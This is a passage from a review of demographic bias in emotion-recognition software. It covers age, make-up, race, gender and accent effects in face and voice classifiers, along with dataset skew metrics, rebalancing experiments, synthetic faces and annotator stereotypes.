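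People tended to give higher ratings for anger and dominance to the neutral faces that the program scored high for anger. An accuracy test cannot reveal a mistake that the program shares with its annotators. The program and the annotators don't share every mistake, because the program's happiness scores did not correlate with people's ratings of happiness.

### Older faces

Palumbo, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Age and Gender Differences in Facial Attractiveness, but Not Emotion Resemblance*, tested whether an ageing face can be mistaken for an emotional one. They described each face with 18 measurements, such as eye height and jaw width, and trained small neural networks to tell neutral faces from happy, angry or surprised ones. All 52 people in the training pictures were in their twenties or thirties. The networks then scored 240 neutral faces from other collections, half from people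 aged 18 to 31 and half from people aged 65 to 91.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the older neutral faces averaged 34.4 for happiness and the younger ones 17.3. Four judges who rated how much each person was smiling found no significant difference between the age groups, so faint smiles are unlikely to explain the gap. With a cut-off of 50, the average older face would not count as happy, but if the scores follow a bell curve, about one in ten older faces would, and almost no younger ones. Palumbo and colleagues suggest that sagging upper eyelids make the eyes look smaller, as smiling does, and that bone loss changes the shape of the jaw.

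The younger faces scored higher for anger, at 54.0 compared with 44.0, but this result is weaker. The neutral faces in the training collection were also those of young adults, yet they averaged only 22.6 for anger. Changing the collection therefore moved the score by about 31 points, three times as much as age did. The happiness scores of young neutral faces varied much less between collections, averaging 19.1 in the training collection and 17.3 in the others.

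Palumbo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which raters saw more anger, contempt, disgust and happiness in older neutral faces than in younger ones. Wrinkles may explain the disagreement about anger, because people notice them and the 18 measurements leave them out. In the same study, CERT, a program that detects facial action units (AUs), was less confident that a neutral face was neutral when the person was old.

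Ageing can cause emotion-recognition software to make two errors about the same face. Narrower eyes can make a person look happy when they aren't, while the smaller eyebrow movements that Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga describe make real surprise or anger harder to detect. Software that monitored nursing-home residents could therefore overstate how content they are. Training on older faces should reduce the first error, since the data would then include narrow eyes without a smile.

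### How a trait becomes a shortcut

A trait that doesn't look like an expression can still affect the score if it is correlated with the expression in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a smile detector on pictures in which 60 per cent of people with make-up are smiling, compared with 40 per cent of people without it. In a new picture, the mouth is blurred and fits a smile and a straight face equally well. The best estimate of the chance of a smile is 60 per cent if the person wears make-up and 40 per cent if not. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, the detector would label the same mouth as smiling on a person with make-up and as not smiling on a person without it.

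Make-up affects the estimate much less when the mouth is clear. If the mouth fits a smile 20 times better than a straight face, the estimates are 97 and 93 per cent, and both people count as smiling. The algorithm learns to use make-up as a shortcut because it raises accuracy on the training pictures. It also raises accuracy in ordinary tests, which use pictures from the same source.

In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) looked for such shortcuts in a smile classifier they had trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which smiling correlates with several other labelled attributes. The table shows the classifier's errors for some of these attributes.

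| People in the test pictures | Accuracy (%) | Unsmiling faces classed as smiling (%) | Smiling faces missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With heavy make-up | 90.2 | 19.0 | 4.1 |
| Without heavy make-up | 88.7 | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| With a goatee | 88.6 | 10.5 | 13.0 |
| Without a goatee | 89.4 | 14.7 | 6.7 |
| Labelled young | 90.0 | 13.4 | 6.5 |
| Not labelled young | 87.2 | 17.7 | 8.2 |

The classifier found more false smiles on faces with make-up and missed fewer real ones, which looks like a shifted offset. For goatees the pattern was reversed. Accuracy barely differs in either comparison because the changes in the two error rates largely cancel out, so a developer who checked only accuracy would find little wrong. The classifier made more errors of both kinds on people without the "young" label, which looks more like extra noise.

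These comparisons cannot show that make-up itself changed the answer, because people who wear it differ from others in many ways. Denton and colleagues therefore edited the faces. They trained an image generator that turns a list of 128 numbers into a face, and worked out which direction of change in those numbers separates faces with an attribute from faces without it. To keep smiles out of that direction, they used equal numbers of smiling and unsmiling people on both sides. They could then add or remove make-up gradually and measure the effect:

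sensitivity = average of (smile score after the edit − smile score before it)

A classifier that ignores make-up would have a sensitivity of zero to it. This classifier responded to several attributes, including make-up, age and beard stubble, and its label for some faces switched between "smiling" and "not smiling" although the mouth looked almost the same. Scores changed most for faces with initial scores between 0.3 and 0.7, where the classifier was unsure, as in the example of the blurred mouth.

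The edits were less precise than the method's description suggests. Adding make-up often changed the hair too, and sometimes removed a beard, because these features occur together in the photographs. Denton and colleagues also checked by eye, without a panel of raters, that the mouths had stayed the same, so slight changes to the lips could explain some of the switches. The experiment is good evidence that the classifier used more than the mouth, but weaker evidence about which trait it used.

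### Smiling faces and negative emotions

*Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) is the best-known test of commercial software. Rhue ran 400 official portraits of professional basketball players through two products, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. The players were all men and similar in age, build and clothing, which removed many other differences between the pictures. On average, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as White players, and Microsoft's product scored them as three times as contemptuous.

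In The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, Rhue compares two smiling basketball players, Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is White. Face++ gave them nearly the same smile score, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100. Yet it rated Collison 39.2 per cent happy and 27 per cent angry, and Hayward 59.7 per cent happy and 0.13 per cent angry. Microsoft's software rated both men as happy, but it also rated Collison as slightly contemptuous.

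The gap remained when Rhue matched players on how much they smiled, but its pattern differed between the products. Face++ gave Black players higher anger scores at every level of smiling, much like a fixed offset. In Microsoft's product, the gap appeared when the expression was ambiguous and disappeared as the smile widened, as a shortcut would produce. However, the matching relied on smile scores from software that might also measure Black and White faces differently. The results cover only the 2018 versions of two products and cannot distinguish a learned association from a camera's poorer exposure of dark skin.

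In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) extended the comparison to seven groups and two research models, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB, both large datasets of faces from the web. They ran both models on FairFace, a collection of 108,000 photographs in which annotators had recorded each person's perceived race. They then drew up to 50 pictures for each combination of model, race and predicted emotion, 2,650 in all, and noted by hand whether each person was smiling or had a neutral face.

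Khan and Stinson then looked at the pictures for which a model had predicted anger, sadness, contempt or disgust. Among White people in these pictures, 23.4 per cent were smiling. The share was significantly higher for Black people (33 per cent), Indian people (35.2 per cent), East Asian people (35.6 per cent) and Southeast Asian people (37.7 per cent). The shares for Latino people (29.8 per cent) and Middle Eastern people did not differ significantly from the share for White people. They concluded that the models were more likely to predict a negative emotion for non-White people when they were smiling.

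That conclusion does not follow from these percentages alone. The share of smiles among negative predictions is different from the share of smiling people who get a negative prediction, and the first also depends on how many people in each group smile. Let s be the proportion of a group who are smiling, e the rate at which a model gives smiling faces a negative emotion, and h the rate at which it does so for other faces. Then

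share of smiles among negative predictions = s·e / (s·e + (1 − s)·h)

Suppose e is 5 per cent and h is 20 per cent for every group. If 55 per cent of the White people, 66 per cent of the Black people and 71 per cent of the Southeast Asian people in the photographs are smiling, the formula gives about 23, 33 and 38 per cent. A model with the same error rates for every group would then reproduce the published figures. Khan and Stinson mention that most people in FairFace are smiling but do not give the rate for each group.

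Their figures for neutral faces make this innocent explanation harder to accept. Neutral faces made up 32.7 per cent of the negative predictions for White people, 51.2 per cent for Black people and 53.9 per cent for Indian people. Together, smiles and neutral faces made up 56, 84 and 89 per cent respectively. Only the remainder could be frowns or other expressions that justify a negative prediction. If error rates were equal across the groups, those expressions would have to be about a quarter as common, relative to smiles and neutral faces, among the Black people in FairFace as among the White people, and about a sixth as common among the Indian people. Differences that large are harder to believe than a modest difference in smiling.

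I therefore think the models probably are biased, although the audit doesn't measure by how much. The calculation also relies on the hand labels, so a faint frown that Khan and Stinson overlooked would count as a neutral face. A direct test would count how many smiling people in each group get a negative prediction. Rhue's matching of players by smile is closer to that design, and its comparison of Black and White men also suggests bias.

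Khan and Stinson could not tell whether the training labels contained the same bias, because only 4 per cent of the images they sampled from the two training datasets showed people with the darkest skin tones.

### Posed images in datasets of everyday faces

AffectNet and RAF-DB are in-the-wild datasets, so a developer might expect them to show unposed expressions. Khan and Stinson checked 381 images from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB for signs of posing. They counted a smile as posed if the lips were parted and the corners of the mouth were raised but the cheeks were not. They counted other expressions as posed if the image showed a recognisable actor in a film, had a single-colour background, or showed someone looking straight at the camera under bright artificial light.

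By these rules, 46.5 per cent of the AffectNet images were posed (95 per cent confidence interval 41.3 to 51.6), as were 35.3 per cent of the RAF-DB images (30.4 to 40.2). Khan and Stinson tested the result against the assumption that an in-the-wild dataset has no posed images, but a handful of posed images would have been enough to reject that assumption. The percentages are more informative, but they describe a sample with equal numbers of each emotion label. "Happy" is far more common than the other labels in both datasets, so the proportion of posed images in each full dataset could be higher or lower.

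The rules can also misclassify individual pictures. Most of the judo winners in Barrett and colleagues' review did not raise their cheeks, so a smile without raised cheeks does not prove that someone is posing. A person can also pose outdoors against a busy background and be classed as spontaneous. The figures are best treated as rough estimates, but even half the estimated proportion would mean that many supposedly everyday faces are posed.

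Posed images may encourage shortcuts because people tend to exaggerate when they pose. A model trained mostly on wide smiles and fierce scowls has few examples of faint ones. A larger share of everyday faces may then fall near its cut-off between labels, where make-up, age or skin tone can change the result. Khan and Stinson did not test this, but a developer could by training one model on the posed images and another on the rest.

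### Pitch, accent and gender in voices

Developers can crop hair out of a picture or cover a beard. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* that nothing similar is possible with speech, because the words, the speaker's identity, the accent and the emotion all shape the same sound. Pitch, for example, rises when people are excited, but it also depends on the size of their vocal folds. From one sentence, a program has little basis for distinguishing a naturally high voice from one raised by excitement.

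Leading speech emotion classifiers build on models such as HuBERT and WavLM, which learn general patterns of speech from large amounts of unlabelled audio. Developers then train them further on recordings with emotion labels. Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, did this with CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 clips in which actors express six emotions. They then fitted a second model to predict the size of the classifier's error on each clip from the speaker's sex, age group, race and ethnicity, and from 100 acoustic features. The weight for sex in this second model shows whether errors tend to be larger for men or for women after accounting for the other variables.

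Errors were biased against women for anger, disgust, sadness and neutral speech, and against men for happiness and fear. The largest weights were for happiness, at 0.140 in HuBERT and 0.180 in WavLM. The largest weights against women were for sadness, at 0.068 and 0.073. Most of the weights for age, race and ethnicity were below 0.08. The smallest weights may be due to chance. Ogunnubi and colleagues counted false alarms as well as misses, so a large error for happiness in men could mean that the classifier missed happy men or that it detected happiness in men who were expressing something else.

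*CO-VADA* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier large evaluation in which speech emotion classifiers scored higher for female speakers. This conflicts only partly with Ogunnubi and colleagues' results, in which women fare worse on four emotions and men on two. When the six weights are added together, the total is slightly against men in both models, by 0.039 in HuBERT and 0.072 in WavLM, because the gap for happiness outweighs several others. Whether a study finds that classifiers do better on women or men can therefore depend on which emotions it includes and how it combines them.

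It is hard to tell from real recordings whether the voice itself is responsible, because women may express some emotions more clearly and annotators may expect different emotions from men and women. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, tried to remove these differences with synthetic speech. One speech synthesiser read 120 sentences in every combination of 24 voices and 10 styles, such as cheerful, sad and whispered. The voices covered two genders, three age bands and four accents.

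Two commercial speech models recognised the style in 71.4 and 73.0 per cent of cases when the voice was female, and in 65.2 and 67.9 per cent when it was male. Shamsaie and Modarressi also measured how distinctly ten openly available models represented the styles for each gender, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gender gap was largest for emotion2vec, a model specialised in emotion, at 0.052, compared with 0.038 for HuBERT and 0.036 for WavLM. Word choice cannot explain these gaps, since the male and female voices read the same sentences. The synthesiser still could, if it produces a cheerful female voice more convincingly than a cheerful male one. Repeating the test with other synthesisers would help to settle this.

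There is less evidence that accents are mistaken for emotions. When answering questions about what a speaker had said, the two commercial models were 5.7 and 4.8 points less accurate for Mandarin-accented voices than for General American ones, and the gaps between age bands were 3.2 and 2.5 points. These errors are failures to understand the content, so they do not show that a model mistakes an accent for anger or boredom, or whether general-purpose models score the emotion in accented speech differently.

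### Changing the voice and keeping the emotion

If a classifier has learned to associate female voices with happiness, one remedy is to train it on the same happy performances in male voices. Voice conversion software can produce these clips by changing who seems to be speaking while keeping the words and, ideally, the emotion. Tsai and colleagues tested this idea on data they had deliberately skewed so that, for each emotion, one gender had about 20 times as many clips as the other. One of their CREMA-D training sets had 102 happy clips from women and 5 from men, but 240 angry clips from men and 12 from women.

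Their method, CO-VADA, does not need to know anyone's gender. It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier briefly, so that it learns mainly the easy and common patterns.
2. Within each emotion, rank the clips by how well the classifier predicts their labels. The well-predicted half probably contains the typical speakers, such as happy women, and the other half more of the unusual ones, such as happy men.
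3. Pair clips from the two halves, and convert each well-predicted clip into the voice of its partner.
4. Add the converted clips to the originals and train a new classifier on all of them.

On CREMA-D, with WavLM as the base, the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised an emotion fell from 0.278 to 0.233, so about five-sixths of the gap remained. The gap in how often it predicted each emotion fell from 0.103 to 0.082. Overall performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly changed, going from 0.651 to 0.653.

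The ranking step added little. When Tsai and colleagues converted voices between randomly chosen pairs, the recognition gap fell to 0.240, nearly as low as the 0.233 reached with ranking. The gap for fear fell from 0.279 to 0.229, but the gap for happiness, the largest of the six emotions, only fell from 0.379 to 0.374. This is possibly because a high, lively pitch is common in female voices and is also a sign of happiness, so converting a happy woman's voice into a man's may make it sound less happy. If so, the converted clip keeps a label that no longer fits it.

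Shamsaie and Modarressi changed how the model represents the recordings without altering the recordings themselves. They trained a small add-on to separate information about the words, the voice and the speaking style, using equal numbers of examples from each voice. On real CREMA-D recordings, this reduced the gender gap in average recall from 4.4 to 1.8 points. Recall is the proportion of an emotion's clips that the classifier recognises. Averaging it over emotions lets an advantage for women in happiness cancel an advantage for men in sadness, so a gap of 1.8 points can still hide larger gaps in single emotions.

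## Who is missing from emotion datasets

Most developers start with skewed data because it shows people who were easy to film or who appear in photographs online. Tsai and colleagues, by contrast, had to skew a dataset deliberately to test their voice-conversion method.

The harm from leaving a group out of the data depends on how that group differs from the people recorded. In the earlier example of a flattened slope, calm and angry people scored 2 and 8 in group A but only 1 and 4 in group B. A program trained only on group A would probably put its cut-off near 5 and miss every angry person in group B. Adding a few recordings from group B could move the cut-off to about 3, which works for both groups.

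But if calm people in group A scored 5 instead of 2, no single cut-off would work for both groups, however many recordings the developer added. The program would have to tell the groups apart and apply a different rule to each.

### Measuring two kinds of skew

*Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of bias in a dataset's composition. A dataset has representational bias if it includes too few people from some group, and stereotypical bias if a group appears mostly with certain emotions. It can have either one without the other.

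The table shows angry and happy faces in the training images of AffectNet, using counts from Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Heritage*.

| Label | Women | Men | Total | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 6,962 | 17,803 | 24,765 | 28% |
| Happy | 79,797 | 54,241 | 134,038 | 60% |
| Both | 86,759 | 72,044 | 158,803 | 55% |

For representational bias, the 2023 paper recommends a measure from ecology, the effective number of species:

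ENS = exp(−Σ p ln p)

In this formula, p is each group's share of the dataset, and ENS is the number of equal-sized groups that would be just as diverse. Women make up 0.546 of the faces in the table and men 0.454, so the sum is 0.689 and ENS is 1.99, almost the maximum of 2. The racial balance is much less even. White people appear in 68 per cent of all AffectNet's training images, and ENS for the seven racial groups is only 3.15.

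For stereotypical bias, the paper recommends Cramér's V, which compares each count with the count expected if gender and emotion were unrelated. Women make up 54.6 per cent of the faces in the table, so about 13,530 of the 24,765 angry faces should be women's. The real number is 6,568 lower. The formula adds up such differences over all the cells:

χ² = Σ (count − expected count)² / expected count

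V = √(χ² / (n × m))

Here n is the number of images, and m is one less than the smaller of the number of groups and the number of emotions, so m is 1 for two groups and two emotions. The table gives a χ² of about 8,326 and a V of 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). By a common convention, a V of 0.1 is weak, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is strong. A developer who only checked that the dataset had similar numbers of men and women would miss this association.

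AffectNet has no record of who is in its photographs, so the researchers estimated gender and race with a program trained on the FairFace collection. They put its accuracy at above 92 per cent for gender and above 75 per cent for race. Its mistakes may not be random, because lowered brows make a face look dominant as well as angry, and the program might mistake some scowling women for men. Even if 8 per cent of the angry faces were women whom the program had mistaken for men, women would still make up only 36 per cent of the angry faces. The counts also depend on the emotion labels, which annotators may have skewed by expecting anger from men.

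### Small samples of young adults

Laboratory datasets are often small. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga examined 26 of them, released between 1998 and 2018, with a total of 1,121 people. Half the datasets have fewer than 30 people. In a random sample of 28 people, a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population would be absent about a quarter of the time.

Laboratories rarely sample at random, however. Many recruit their own students, which probably explains why the mean age was between 20 and 30 in all but one of the 14 datasets that reported it. 4DFAB, a set of three-dimensional face recordings from 180 people, has the widest age range, from 5 to 75, but very young people made up only 2.8 per cent of its participants and older people 5.5 per cent.

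The four datasets of bodily signals include 102 people in total. In one of them, WESAD, 3 of the 15 participants are women. Only one of the four papers mentions ethnic background, which was the same for everyone in that study. Some people's hair can also exclude them from brain-wave recordings.

Papers on general-purpose datasets also rarely report health or disability, so a developer usually cannot tell whether anyone in a dataset had depression, Parkinson's disease or facial palsy.

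*Representational bias in expression and annotation of emotions in audiovisual databases* (Saakyan, Hakobyan and Drimalla, 2021) reviewed 130 datasets of faces and voices from 1996 to 2020. Most of the 94 that reported gender had similar numbers of men and women. Only 49 gave an age range, and the average range was 20 to 45.

Only 53 datasets included any information about race or ethnicity. White people appeared in 33 datasets and averaged 81 per cent of the participants in them. Black people appeared in only 8 and averaged 9 per cent of the participants in those. Latino people averaged 7 per cent in the datasets that included them. The full collection may be less diverse than these figures suggest, since researchers who recruit a varied sample have more reason to report it.

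### Faces from the web

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compared 20 face datasets in 2023 and found that those gathered from the web include a wider range of people but tend to pair them less evenly with emotions. Web searches tend to return more happy women and angry men. In most laboratory datasets, every participant performs every emotion, so no group is overrepresented in any particular emotion. However, some laboratory datasets record only certain emotions from each person, and a few of these were as stereotyped by age or race as the web datasets. None of the 20 had a strong association between demographic group and emotion, as measured by Cramér's V.

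Dataset rankings depend on the metrics used. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor, 2025) applied seven metrics to four large web datasets: AffectNet, ExpW, Fer2013 and RAF-DB. It found significant demographic bias in all four, especially in race, with AffectNet the most biased overall and Fer2013 the least. The 2023 comparison, which used other metrics, had recommended ExpW. A developer would do better to check how many people from the intended users' demographic groups are in a dataset, because an overall score can hide the gap that affects those users.

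The link between men and anger also appears in LAION-5B, a set of billions of captioned web images that was not collected for emotion research. Developers use it to train image generators. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about a million of its links, downloaded the 464,161 images still available and found 79,902 usable faces. Adults aged 20 to 39 were heavily overrepresented, and 50 to 60 per cent of the faces were White.

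The FairFace program classed 57 to 61 per cent of the faces as male, while another program, DeepFace, classed more than 70 per cent as male. The choice of program affected the estimate far more than sampling error, which was about half a percentage point.

The researchers used Ducher's Z to measure how closely each group was tied to each emotion. Z runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the two are unrelated. Z was 0.42 for men and anger and 0.19 for women and happiness. If men make up 59 per cent of all the faces, a Z of 0.42 means they make up about 76 per cent of the angry ones.

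The confidence interval for men and anger is narrow, from 0.40 to 0.43, but it covers only sampling error. The emotion labels came from another program, Emo-AffectNet, which was trained on existing emotion datasets and matches 66 per cent of AffectNet's test labels. If those datasets link anger to men, the program may label ambiguous male faces angry, and some of the association would then come from the program instead of LAION-5B. Human labels for a few thousand of the faces would help show how much, provided the annotators did not also expect men to look angry.

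### The missing record of annotators

Datasets include information about their annotators even less often than about their participants. In the review by Saakyan and colleagues, only 61 of the 130 datasets had information on whether the ratings came from participants, outside annotators or both. Only 18 included the annotators' gender, 13 their race or ethnicity and 9 their age. Of those 13, Black annotators appeared in one and Latino annotators in one.

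If a dataset does not record who its annotators were, some questions cannot be answered later. For example, a developer who suspects that young annotators misread older faces cannot compare younger and older annotators without knowing their ages. Collecting more older faces will not help if the same kind of annotator labels them. Asking annotators for their age, gender and background would cost little compared with filming participants, although small teams would have to avoid making individuals identifiable.

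### Does balancing the sample remove the gap?

In an appendix to the 2023 comparison, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues tested how the gender mix of the training data affects a model. They drew training sets of about 117,000 images from AffectNet, keeping the number of images for each emotion fixed and varying the share of women from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained a neural network three times at each step and measured its recall for each emotion and gender on the same test images.

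Removing all women from the training set did little harm to performance. Recall of women's anger was about 20 per cent higher with an all-female training set than with an all-male one, and recall of the other emotions varied by at most 10 per cent.

The damage was much greater when women were missing from only one emotion. In one training set, all the happy faces were male, but the other emotions had equal numbers of men and women. The network trained on it recognised fewer than 40 per cent of happy women, compared with more than 85 per cent when women made up more than a tenth of the happy faces. It recognised happy women less well than a network trained on no women at all, even though its training set contained 31,565 images of women.

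The likely reason is a shortcut like the one between make-up and smiles. The skewed set contained no happy women, so a feminine appearance became evidence against happiness. In the all-male set, gender could not help predict the emotion, and what the network learned from men's smiles also worked for women's. Men's and women's smiles in AffectNet are apparently similar enough for this to work, perhaps because so many of the images are posed.

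Recall of anger was more sensitive to the gender mix. In another experiment, the researchers skewed the gender balance of happy and angry faces in opposite directions. With equal numbers of men and women, recall of anger was about 40 per cent for both. For each gender, it rose fairly steadily with that gender's share of the angry faces, from about 10 per cent when there were none to about 60 per cent when all the angry faces were of that gender.

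The researchers attribute the difference to happiness being easier to recognise. The number of images may also matter, since a tenth of the happy faces is more than 5,400 images and a tenth of the angry faces is about 700. Balancing removed most of the gender gap in anger, but the network still missed most angry faces of both genders.

*Biased Heritage* extended the experiments to race, with 198 models in all. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues checked how well the metrics for a training set predicted seven measures of bias in the model, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match perfectly. Cramér's V had correlations of 0.53 to 0.70 with all seven. The measures of representational bias had correlations close to zero, but in experiments that varied only representation, the highest correlation was 0.83. Representation therefore affects the model, but the larger effect of stereotypical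 bias can hide this.

Skewed training sets also raised the models' error rate by up to 5 per cent, so accuracy and equal treatment did not conflict in these experiments.

Balancing a dataset by discarding images can reduce accuracy. In one study, researchers balanced AffectNet by race. For each emotion, they cut every racial group to the size of the smallest, which reduced the images of White people from 192,528 to 14,910. They also left out Indian and Southeast Asian people because there were too few images of them. Error rates were 8 per cent higher than in the gender experiments, which the researchers attribute to the smaller training sets.

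Differences between racial groups remained even when the training set was balanced, but some may be noise. The test set has 3,488 images across seven emotions. If its racial mix matches that of the training images, only about 36 images per emotion show Black people. A recall of 60 per cent measured on 36 images has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so a few groups of this size could easily differ by 10 points or more by chance.

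Unequal performance also has causes unrelated to the number of images. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga cite work showing that women's faces are on average more alike than men's, and that controlling for beards and make-up evens out performance further. Another cause is the type of model. Hosseini and colleagues compared seven models and found the most bias in ViT and CLIP, which use the newer transformer design, although these were often at least as accurate as the others. Two older designs, ResNet and XceptionNet, showed the least bias.

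The rebalancing experiments also left out groups whose expressions probably resemble those of the people who remained, as in the example where a cut-off of 3 suits both groups. Leaving out people with facial palsy could do far more harm, because the smiles in the remaining images would be a poor guide to theirs. A developer would need recordings of them even to measure the harm.

### Filling the gaps with synthetic faces

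Balancing a dataset across several traits at once can leave very few real images for each combination. AffectNet's training set has only 48 disgusted faces of Southeast Asian people. Dividing them by gender and into nine age bands would leave fewer than three images per combination on average. An image generator could, in principle, supply as many more as a developer wanted.

But synthetic faces can have the same gaps as real ones. Hosseini and colleagues cite earlier work in which synthetic face datasets reproduced the bias of the real datasets they were based on. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested eight image generators, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. They requested portraits of "a person" and of a happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful person. They collected 1,000 faces for each generator and prompt, 56,000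 in all, and used the FairFace program to estimate each face's age, gender and race.

When the prompt named no emotion, six of the eight generators produced people aged 20 to 39 more than 80 per cent of the time. Black women under 40 made up 1.3 per cent of the faces on average, compared with an estimated 5.3 per cent of the world's population, and four generators produced none. The comparison with the world's population is somewhat unfair on age, because the population includes children and few people would expect a child when they ask for a portrait of a person. Comparing prompts with and without an emotion avoids this problem.

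Adding "angry" to the prompt cut the share of people aged 20 to 39 from 80.3 to 40.4 per cent and raised the share aged 40 to 59 from 7.5 to 53.8 per cent. With "disgusted", the share of White faces rose from 49.0 to 81.4 per cent and the share of Asian faces fell from 26.3 to 2.1 per cent. The share of men rose with all four negative emotions, including sadness and fear, which people more often associate with women. Happiness changed the demographic mix least.

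These shifts are too large to be explained by errors in the FairFace program. Wei and colleagues tested it on faces generated from prompts that specified age, gender and race. It identified the requested gender at least 97 per cent of the time for every emotion, and it seldom confused young, middle-aged and old faces. Wei and colleagues suspect that the generators learned the associations from their training images. LAION-5B does link anger with men, but nobody has publicly audited the Chinese generators' data in similar depth.

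A developer who built a dataset from prompts such as "an angry person" would therefore introduce stereotypical bias, the type of bias that did the most damage in the rebalancing experiments. The same check suggests that specifying age, gender and race in the prompt would largely prevent this.

Balancing a dataset with generated faces would not ensure that their expressions are realistic. Wei and colleagues measured who appeared in the images, not whether real people of that age or race show the emotion that way. If a generator's training data had few angry older Black women, it may give them the scowl common among middle-aged White men. The developer could then reach a perfect ENS and a Cramér's V of zero without adding any information about how older Black women show anger.

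Synthetic faces are therefore more promising for breaking shortcuts than for teaching a model new expressions. A developer needs only the same smile on men and women to stop a model from treating a feminine appearance as evidence against happiness, but the model needs realistic examples to recognise a smile changed by facial palsy. A developer could test whether synthetic images help by training one model with them and another without, then comparing their recall on real people from the missing group.

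## Annotators' stereotypes about gender, age and race

A dataset can contain equal numbers of smiling men and women and still be skewed if annotators are more likely to label a woman's smile as happy than a man's. Changing who is in the pictures does not correct this, because the error is in the labels.

According to *Not Only Top-Down*, people generally expect happiness, sadness and fear from women, and anger, contempt, disgust and pride from men. Beliefs about how men and women express emotion are also two to four times as pronounced as beliefs about differences in their personality or mental abilities. *What's in a Face?* cites evidence that women do smile more and men do display more anger. An annotator who relies on these expectations when a face is ambiguous may therefore be right more often overall, but will tend to mislabel angry women and happy men. Make-up had a similar effect on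 the smile classifier that Denton and colleagues tested.

### Angry men and happy women

The best-known experiments are in *The Confounded Nature of Angry Men and Happy Women*, by Becker, Kenrick and colleagues (2007). They first asked 126 students to imagine either an angry or a happy face. Of those who imagined an angry face, 75 per cent pictured a man, compared with 39 per cent of those who imagined a happy one.

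Another 38 students sorted photographs of six men and six women as angry or happy, as fast as they could. They were faster and more accurate at recognising anger on men and happiness on women, a pattern that *Stereotypical Processing of Emotional Faces* calls the angry-men-happy-women bias. The effect was large, with a partial eta squared (the share of variation an effect explains once other effects are set aside) of 0.49 for speed and 0.56 for accuracy. These figures are high partly because the study compared each student's responses with that student's other responses.

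The men in the photographs might have posed anger more intensely than the women, so Becker and colleagues repeated the task with computer-generated faces whose mouths and brows moved by the same amount. The effect remained but was much smaller, at 0.19 for speed and 0.20 for accuracy. The paper gives 21 participants for this experiment, but its statistics fit a sample of about 31.

In a further experiment, 49 students saw each face for less than a tenth of a second. They mistook men's neutral faces for angry ones 19.3 per cent of the time and women's 12.1 per cent of the time. Annotators can look for much longer, so they may make fewer such mistakes.

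These results could come from stereotypes or from the shape of the face. In the photograph experiment, 13 students associated men with happiness and women with anger on a word-sorting test, yet they too showed the usual bias. In the last experiment, putting male clothing on an androgynous figure made its face look more masculine but no angrier, while lowering its brow ridge made the face look both more masculine and angrier. Becker and colleagues conclude that masculine faces share features with angry ones, although they do not rule out a role for learning. This fits Albohn and Adams's finding that low eyebrows make a neutral face look angry. If shape is the main cause, warning annotators about stereotypes may not help much.

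Later results are mixed. *Angry facial expressions bias gender categorization in children and adults* reports that anger made adults, and children as young as five or six, more likely to call a face male. But it also cites a study by Ursula Hess and colleagues in which people rated anger on an androgynous face as more intense when the face had a woman's hairline. Hess and colleagues attributed this to surprise at an unexpected combination. Stereotypes may therefore make people slower to recognise a woman's anger but also lead them to rate it as more intense. Annotators of most web datasets choose a category, which is closer to sorting faces than to rating intensity.

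### Prejudice and anger in Black faces

Kurt Hugenberg and Galen Bodenhausen tested how race affects the reading of facial expressions in *Facing Prejudice* (2003). They made computer-generated faces in Black and White versions that differed only in skin tone and hair. In the first experiment, 24 White American students watched each face change from anger to happiness over 16 seconds and pressed a key when they no longer saw anger. The students also took the Implicit Association Test, which measures how much more easily someone pairs White names with pleasant words and Black names with unpleasant ones than the reverse.

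Students with more implicit prejudice on this test saw anger last longer on Black faces (standardised slope 0.46) but not on White faces (0.09). In a second experiment with 24 other students, those with more implicit prejudice saw anger appear sooner on Black faces. How warmly students said they felt towards each group did not predict their responses in either experiment.

With 24 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to be statistically significant, so small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect. The experiments also compare more prejudiced students with less prejudiced ones, which does not establish that the average student saw more anger in Black faces.

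*Ambiguity in social categorization* (Hugenberg and Bodenhausen, 2004) reports a related experiment with faces of ambiguous race. People with more implicit prejudice were more likely to classify angry faces as Black. Again, explicit prejudice made no difference. Axt, Bar-Anan and Vianello, in *The Relation Between Evaluation and Racial Categorization of Emotional Faces*, repeated the task in two studies with over 7,000 people in total, none of whom identified as Black.

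The link with implicit prejudice appeared again, but it was weak. In the first study, implicit prejudice correlated with the tendency to classify angry faces as Black at between 0.12 and 0.26, depending on the test. Openly stated preferences also predicted the tendency, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.23, contrary to the earlier result. Against the stereotype, participants on average classified slightly more happy faces (60.5 per cent) than angry ones (59.1 per cent) as Black. In the second study, this difference grew to 13 percentage points. Other studies, including *Look black in anger* (Hutchings, 2008), had found angry faces more likely to be classified as Black, while another had found no difference.

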